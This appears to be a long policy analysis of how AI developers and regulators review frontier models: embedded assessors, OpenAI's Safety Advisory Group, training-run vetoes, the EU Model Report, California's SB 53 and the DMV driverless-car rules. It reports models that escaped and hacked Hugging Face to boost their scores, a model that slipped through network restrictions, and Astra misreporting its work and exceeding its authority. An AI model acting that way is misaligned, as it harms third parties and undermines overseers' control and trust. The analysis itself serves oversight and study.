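Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others.

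In October, METR had set out a fuller standard, under which evaluators would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the study METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of the research teams and decides much of what they can investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Thezvi objects that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired and who think the terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

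OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under test. That may be true of some claims, but it doesn't address the complaint that Altman promised something broader. OpenAI also sets the terms itself, so it can narrow them again.

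Still, the terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones.

The most useful new term may be the right to describe what OpenAI withholds. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined. Readers can then treat a refusal as they would a missing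 test report, but not with confidence, because OpenAI may have a legitimate reason to protect a trade secret, and a redacted report conceals the evidence they would need to tell whether it does.

The remaining safeguards can be compared with Gujarat's reforms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI still chose Transluce and must approve the staff it sends, although Transluce says this screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Nobody has agreed to repeat a random sample of the assessors' work. The nearest substitute is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and can hear its complaints about access. The committee can check whether the published report matches the findings, but it would need its own experts to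 judge whether the findings are correct.

### When the laboratory pays its evaluators

Few organisations can afford to work as Transluce does, so most plans for regular evaluation assume that developers will pay. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's approach to outside testing. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised the policy, reports that OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the result. That removes the reward for a favourable report but not the hope of another contract, which was also part of the problem in Gujarat.

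Anthropic has proposed a rule on evaluators' independence in a draft bill it presented to American lawmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes periodic evaluations by independent third parties registered with the Department of Commerce. Laboratories could pay these evaluators only if the payment doesn't affect the evaluators' independence. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg the bill would require companies to let independent evaluators review their models routinely.

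The payment rule has the right aim, but an official would struggle to tell whether a fee had influenced a judgement. Random assignment and a central fund are easier to verify. Registration could also help if the department can withdraw it, because an evaluator would then have a stake of its own.

An evaluator with more clients has more to lose if it is caught hiding a danger. Suppose each laboratory it evaluates brings in the same profit, and an honest report of danger would cost it that laboratory's business. An evaluator with ten clients would keep nine by being honest. If it hid the finding, it would keep all ten unless someone discovered the deception, in which case it would lose its registration and all its business. Hiding the finding is more profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. For an evaluator with two clients, the threshold is 50%. If independent staff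 repeated one evaluation in five and always caught a hidden finding, they would therefore keep the larger evaluator honest but not the smaller one.

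## Decision power in AI companies' review bodies

The assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 can publish findings, but they can't stop a launch. That power lies inside the company, where a standing group of staff reviews major releases and executives decide on them. Such a group's power depends on which proposals reach it, whether it can delay them, and what happens to members who object.

### A proposal under OpenAI's framework

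OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and the company published a second version in April 2025. In a separate governance document for regulators, published in May 2026, the company still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model only if the company's framework covers it. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and major changes to how people can use an existing model. It usually doesn't cover small updates unless the model's abilities increase sharply and unexpectedly. In unclear cases, the advisory group decides whether the framework applies, so a product team can't exempt its own launch by calling it minor.

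Every covered model undergoes automated tests. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results in the Capabilities Report. Before deciding whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, the group can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. If every score stays below its indicative threshold, the group may clear the model without further work. The people who design the automated tests therefore have a large influence on which models are examined closely.

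If a model has crossed a threshold, the group then judges the safeguards described in the Safeguards Report. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The group also considers what rivals have released. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

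The chief executive or a designate then decides, with or without the group's advice, because the framework does not allow the group to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one.

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But the company's Preparedness Framework does not require a disagreement between the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive to reach the board before launch. If the board reverses a decision after launch, it can withdraw access to the model but cannot undo what users have already done with it.

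A veto would change the outcome only where the group and the chief executive disagree despite seeing the same evidence. Suppose the group has the public's threshold of 0.10, the chief executive has an *L* of 3 and a threshold of 0.25, and the evidence is equally likely to put the probability of danger anywhere between 0 and 1. They agree on 85 of every 100 proposals. On the other 15, the group advises waiting and the chief executive launches. On average, the public gains 0.05 per proposal if the group decides and loses 0.06 if the chief executive does.

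A very cautious group can also be better for the public than a bold executive. A group with a threshold of 0.027 would still gain the public 0.02 per proposal. An executive would do better than that group only with a threshold between 0.027 and 0.17.

This calculation treats the group's members as fixed, but executives choose them. If a seat carried a veto, executives might pass over the most cautious or independent candidates, and the group could miss more problems. Granting vetoes without changing who appoints the members could therefore make reviews worse.

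### Vetoes over training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed stronger powers over the decision to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this stage of training. They don't apply to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

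Under OpenAI's recommendations, several senior leaders would review the safety case for each training run, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI had begun to apply the recommendations when it published them. A head of safety with this veto has more power over a training run than anyone on the advisory group has over a release.

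The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would count both in their performance reviews. This would give them a stake in safety, but its strength would depend on how heavily the reviews weighted incidents against finishing on time. If an incident lowers a manager's review as much as an on-time run raises it, her *L* is 1 and she will accept a 50% chance of danger. To give her the public's threshold, the review would have to count an incident nine times as heavily as an on-time run.

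thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, summarises the rest of the procedure. Reviewers write dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and set down the likely reasons. Staff report misalignment incidents to more senior people as the incidents get more severe, auditors check the process, and the company keeps the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version. A pre-mortem makes it easier to raise a danger without accusing a colleague. But everyone knows that the exercise calls for criticism, and experiments suggest that assigned critics influence a group less than people who actually disagree.

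Thezvi would extend the vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders gives a reason to agree, arguing that people who have spent a long time building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. Two of the three leaders with a veto run the research that produces the systems they judge.

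OpenAI has gone furthest in rules for stopping a run that is already under way. By August it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. IT之家 reported in November that a new "Control Room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

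An unresolved alert stops a training run, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. This makes sense because a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. If a real escape does 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, staff should pause whenever an alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. Delaying a product launch does more harm than pausing a training run, but the company could apply the same default to it. At present, a release can go ahead despite an unresolved objection in the advisory group.

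OpenAI's November account of its practice is less definite about the group's role. OpenAI writes that the judgements that decide whether a model advances from one stage to the next "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. Under that wording, a model could pass a safety review that the group never saw.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two leading American developers divide the power differently. The table follows their 2025 policies.

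| Company | Who reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate; the board can reverse |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with comments from staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision and evidence before release |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and compliance councils | The "appropriate" council approves the plan for responding to the risk |

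Anthropic gives a safety official a share in the final decision, whereas OpenAI's safety group only advises. On paper, Google's councils have even more power, because they approve plans instead of commenting on them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a passage naming Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An employee with an objection can't tell from this passage which council has to approve a model or what happens if two councils disagree.

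Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which are due every few months and assess the danger from the company's models and the safeguards against it. In some circumstances, outside reviewers also examine a Risk Report. Anthropic tried out the format in 2025 with a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. An internal team whose job is to find flaws in Anthropic's safety arguments critiqued the report, and METR reviewed it from outside.

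A Risk Report can cover several models and their combined effect, which a review of one launch may miss. But a report published every few months doesn't control each launch. If Anthropic releases a model between two reports, the next one can only describe a risk the company has already taken.

Version 3 also weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic now won't necessarily pause if it has no significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An internal reviewer who found safeguards missing could once cite a rule that required a pause. Now she also has to persuade others that the company has a significant lead, which her tests of the model can't establish. Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival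 takes the lead.

OpenAI's exception for rivals is narrower as written, because it requires a public admission and applies only after a rival's release. Both companies nonetheless let competition influence the safety decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies of three developers all set conditions for halting development, but stated only an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

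### Launches that went around the reviewers

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared it said that a small trial had mixed in results from an early version of the model. It said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

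OpenAI's directors apparently didn't know about the test either. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), they found out when an employee stopped one of them after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one.

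The joint board's authority was clear enough, but it failed because Microsoft's engineers could launch without its approval and nobody had a duty to tell the directors when they did. Approval given after a trial has begun is also a weak check, because reviewers then have to justify stopping something that seems to be working.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts who could only advise the company. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers.

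On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to place Taser drones in schools. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Board members said they had pleaded with the company before the announcement to pull back. Nine of the twelve resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. Smith said he had meant to start a conversation and that the company was a long way from a product.

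The members' resignations, and the publicity around them, had an effect that their vote had not. But a member can resign only once, and each resignation leaves the company with fewer critics at the next decision. Resignation also works only for people who can speak publicly and afford to leave. Outside experts usually can, but an employee with unvested shares may find it much harder.

### What OpenAI's reviews missed before the Hugging Face attack

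OpenAI was testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI said that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyberattack requests so that it could measure their full ability. The models found a way online and attacked Hugging Face's systems for data that would raise their scores, instead of solving the problems with the tools provided.

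OpenAI's framework calls for staff to estimate what an attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that hardly ever refuses. The results go into a Capabilities Report, so the advisory group reads about a dangerous ability after someone has already run the model in its most dangerous form. Before 2026 this order did little harm, because a model that failed a test only gave a bad answer.

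The framework lets OpenAI bring a model under review during development if its forecasts point to severe risk. But Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A rule that protects against only the models already believed to be dangerous fails when people underestimate a model's danger.

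DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could ship on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes such reports seriously, has internal channels for them, and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers found.

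The employees who sent the two warnings that proved right wanted monitoring, not a cancellation. OpenAI later made monitoring compulsory, and it uses an estimated 20% more computing for the activity it covers. Executives receive many warnings, and these two are easier to pick out in hindsight. The emails also went straight to people with a deadline to meet. If the advisory group had received them, it could at least have asked for a deep dive.

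The same article reports that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security, and Altman is not closely involved. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designate accepts the residual risk for the company. If that person is far from the work, their approval means little unless the people close to it are required to report their concerns.

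OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved during limited use by staff, in ways that the evaluations before deployment had not captured. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited use. The restricted release could make up for what the review before launch had missed because the model was still easy to withdraw.

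### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

After the attack, outsiders argued about whether the models had reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level, called Critical. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems and developing working attacks on them, without human help. An expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) said the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this case didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

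Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have Critical abilities. It then paused the Astra work that didn't meet new, stricter controls and let other Astra training and testing continue, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify. But it was writing the standard, applying it and revising the framework in the same weeks. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the leadership has the final say on those too.

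Definitions also determine how many incidents reviewers hear about. The *New York Times* article counted about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems hacked organisations or tried to, while California's lawsuit cites about 80 incidents. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders have approved its guardrails, and thezvi links that request to reports of tens of thousands of incidents. The states' claims are allegations, and the counts probably don't measure the same thing, since some may include attempts that safeguards blocked and others may not. Thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if it fails, because a failed escape attempt is a warning that a review body can still use.

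### The model OpenAI held back

Reviewers had more effect in late September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

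Researchers raised concerns during internal testing and the company acted on them before the public had access to the model, which is how a review should work. But this is limited evidence of the reviewers' power, because the product team also had reasons to wait. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen if safety staff and the product team disagreed.

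The pauses in training are a better test, because OpenAI gave something up to make them. It suspended the reinforcement learning of models meant for release for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After a model in training got through a gap in its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards.

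In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Toner called the August pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. But each pause followed an escape or a finding that a model might be Critical. OpenAI has not described a launch that its leadership wanted but delayed after the advisory group opposed it.

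### Whether objectors are safe

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had publicly criticised the company or its industry. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act. Colleagues outside the company credited all three with work on the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

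The researchers and OpenAI agree on very little. The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for advocating safety and that its stated reasons were a pretext, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. In an open letter, they said that they had acted within their duties and that the dismissals were terrifying for those who remained, Mediafax reports in *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. They addressed the letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, and asked them to protect open discussion about safety.

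OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the researchers had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety organisation. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that anyone had lost a job for raising concerns and agreed with the letter that the industry must keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

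Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence because OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was. Missing evidence would normally count against the party that holds it, but an employer also has an ordinary reason to keep personnel files private. The researchers may have both broken a rule and been unwelcome critics. The board committee that received the letter could appoint an independent reviewer to read the file and report whether the company has dismissed non-critics for similar breaches.

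In a similar earlier case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he sent directors a memo about weak security and then received an official warning from human resources, according to *OpenAI #8*. He says the memo was also a major reason for his dismissal, though the company's formal reason was that he had leaked information. According to him, the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. In both cases a safety researcher sent material to outsiders, and the company and the researcher disagreed about whether that was part of the job. A written rule on what staff may share and with whom, with a named person who must answer requests quickly, would remove much of the ambiguity.

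Even a justified dismissal can silence employees who don't know the facts. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and a 50% chance that, if it is, her report would prevent the harm. Her report then has a 5% chance of preventing harm. If she sees a 2% risk of losing her job for reporting, she will speak up as long as preventing the harm matters at least 0.4 times as much to her as her job. If seeing others dismissed raises her estimate of that risk to 20%, preventing the harm has to matter at least four times as much to her as her job. The employees with the weakest evidence stop reporting first, and a review body needs to combine their hints.

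Departures also reduce the number of reviewers. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, and two others who had led safety or alignment teams. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, resigned around the time of the dismissals. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care. OpenAI responded that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down.

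People have disputed the state of OpenAI's testing team since at least 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that most safety-focused leaders had left or moved to other work, and that only two of the five senior staff on the original Safety and Security Committee remained in similar roles. Around the same time, press reports claimed that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety tests since GPT-4. Heidecke replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Both claims can be true, since automated tests are faster and can cover more. But they only test for abilities that someone has already thought of, and OpenAI's failures in 2026 were mostly of kinds that its tests didn't cover.

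### The powers a review body needs

A review body can only stop launches it sees. If a fifth of dangerous launches never reach it and it catches 90% of the rest, it catches 72% overall. The real rate would probably be lower still, because teams that expect trouble have the most reason to avoid review. Microsoft's trial in India and Axon's drones both went unreviewed although a board existed. A technical lock would be more reliable than a duty to notify. For example, a company's systems could block all use of a new model, including by its own testers, until the review body had entered an approval. The lock should cover evaluations that remove a model's safeguards, which OpenAI's framework treated as a source of evidence for the review rather than something to review.

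The body also needs the power to delay a release, which is weaker than a veto. A written objection from the advisory group could hold a release until the board's committee had heard both sides, within a fixed period such as two weeks. The chief executive could still win the argument, but only by giving directors reasons before the launch. OpenAI has already paused its most important training once for 11 days and once for two weeks, so it can survive a delay of that length. The rule would put a company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals had no such rule, and colleagues would lose patience with the group if it delayed every release.

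Members need protection from the people whose proposals they judge. At OpenAI the leadership appoints members and decides every year whether to reappoint them, so an employee who blocks a launch depends on the same executives for reappointment. The board could instead appoint members for longer terms and approve any dismissal. Saunders asks that, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest take part in such decisions, which suggests including one or two members whose careers don't depend on the company. Protection should also cover employees outside the review bodies, such as the two who warned about monitoring.

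OpenAI already promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. The record would be much more useful if it also included the leadership's reply and each member's own view, written before the group met. If the leadership has followed the group's advice on all of its last 50 launches, the group may have real influence, or it may have learned to recommend only what the leadership will accept. Directors could tell which by comparing members' first opinions with the final recommendation, and could ask why a doubt had disappeared.

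## Review by regulators and the public

Unlike directors who question a launch, regulators are outside the company, and some of them can now demand the developer's reasons for going ahead. In the EU and California, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must give their reasons for releasing a model but don't need permission to release it. Companies do need permission to run driverless cars in California, and they must submit a safety case to get it.

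### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show how companies can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

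A signatory must write a Model Report for each model the duties cover. In it, the company must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The company must describe its risk assessment and safeguards, and include any reports from independent evaluators. It can go without outside evaluators only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

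The company must submit the report to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, by the time it releases the model in the EU. The office receives it almost entirely unredacted, while the public gets a summary at most. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter version containing the reasons for proceeding and wait up to 15 working days for the rest, so officials may not see the full evidence until three weeks after the launch. If they then find a fault, the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded.

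Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model or appoint experts to test it. It can also require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. The fine gives the company a stake in following the rules, but that stake doesn't grow with the harm a model does.

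The weak point is that each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable" risk. In the running example, a developer with a loss of 1 could call any risk below 50% acceptable and write a consistent report, even though the public's limit is 10%. The Commission can dispute the criteria, but the code sets no numerical limit for it to enforce.

OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet both the EU code and California's law. The framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI treats whatever testers get a model to do as the minimum it can do, and has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, as NASA's procedure did for launches before Challenger. But in explaining how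 OpenAI accepts risk, the framework refers to "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins" without saying how likely a billion-dollar incident could be before the company held a model back, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's deployment threshold is anywhere near the public's.

### California's duty to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining their safety standards and how they assess risk. Before each deployment, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took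 part. The law does not require officials to approve the framework or the reports. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that makes false statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, was much stricter, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two. SB 1047 would have required companies to have safety protocols and a shutdown capability in place before training a model, and to undergo an independent audit every year. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Penalties would have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

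If the computing for a model cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation. The $1 million fine under SB 53 equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company that only just counts as large under that law. If an honest report would delay a launch by a day, the fine alone gives such a company little reason to be honest. SB 53 therefore has to rely on publicity, employees who report violations, and the company's fear of stricter laws.

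After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 adopted mainly the "trust" part of that approach. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the academics' warning that transparency isn't enough, since tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The group expects that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

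Disclosure theory partly supports that criticism. SB 53 names the subjects a developer must cover, so a subject left blank is easy to spot. It is much harder to tell when a developer has reported only its best result on a subject, because nobody outside the company has a list of the tests it ran.

The fullest assessment of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. It describes the law as an answer to a dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait for evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step and want California to follow it by building up its capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government receives enough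 information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that automate AI research.

They also observe that many governments will want confidence that a model has passed appropriate tests before they allow its deployment. SB 53 doesn't give California that choice, because companies don't need the state's permission to deploy a model. One writer has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, all of which the law affects. The publication discloses these ties, which are a reason to look closely at the details the assessment leaves to officials or companies, although people with no connection to either would probably know less about how the law works.

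Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

### A safety case for a driving permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires much more for driverless cars. On 28 April 2026 it adopted rules that allow driverless trucks on the state's roads and require every manufacturer to submit a safety case (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

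The test miles can't establish safety by themselves. If a car covers all 100,000 miles without a death, the 95% confidence limit rules out only a rate above about 3 deaths per 100,000 miles. American drivers average a little over 1 death per 100 million miles, so the test could miss a car more than 2,000 times as deadly. Even a truck's million miles could miss a death rate more than 200 times that average. The rest of the assurance has to come from the argument about how the manufacturer designed and checked the system.

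California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* largely follows the safety engineers' definition of a safety case and requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The case must show that engineering work has ensured the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. It must cover 14 subjects, including the conditions the car can drive in, its tests, its cybersecurity and how it interacts with the emergency services. If staff help the car remotely, the company must give the average and longest delays on the connection and explain how it tested the car's ability to cope with them.

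California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out how the department judges the application. A manufacturer that leaves out one of the 14 subjects must justify the omission, and someone at the company signs each document under penalty of perjury. The DMV reviews the case itself and can consult outside experts. It must approve a complete application if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must refuse if it is undecided. A refused company can ask for a hearing, but the DMV's own director or an official the director appoints conducts it.

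California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why a manufacturer describes how its evidence supports the safety case but doesn't have to submit all of that evidence, which the department says could be "highly technical and voluminous". This spares officials from reading masses of test reports, but it weakens the review by letting the company choose which results to describe. The department can request more information, and a useful first request would be a list of every test the company ran, including the ones it failed.

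The rules also leave a gap after approval. A company must apply again, with an updated safety case, for seven kinds of change, including new areas, longer hours and an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour. A new version of the driving software is not on the list, and a deployment permit has no expiry date. A company could replace most of the software and keep its permit, as long as the car drove in the same places at the same times. The DMV would then have to notice any decline in performance from the data the company regularly reports, such as collisions, system failures and cars stuck in traffic.

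*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reports that manufacturers complained that the DMV's concept of a safety case is broader than the industry standard's, and that the department rejected the complaint. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk". The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised to sue, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn the rules. Some of the design requirements may also intrude on federal powers. The rules are law unless a challenge succeeds, with some provisions taking effect in stages.

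### The United Nations rules

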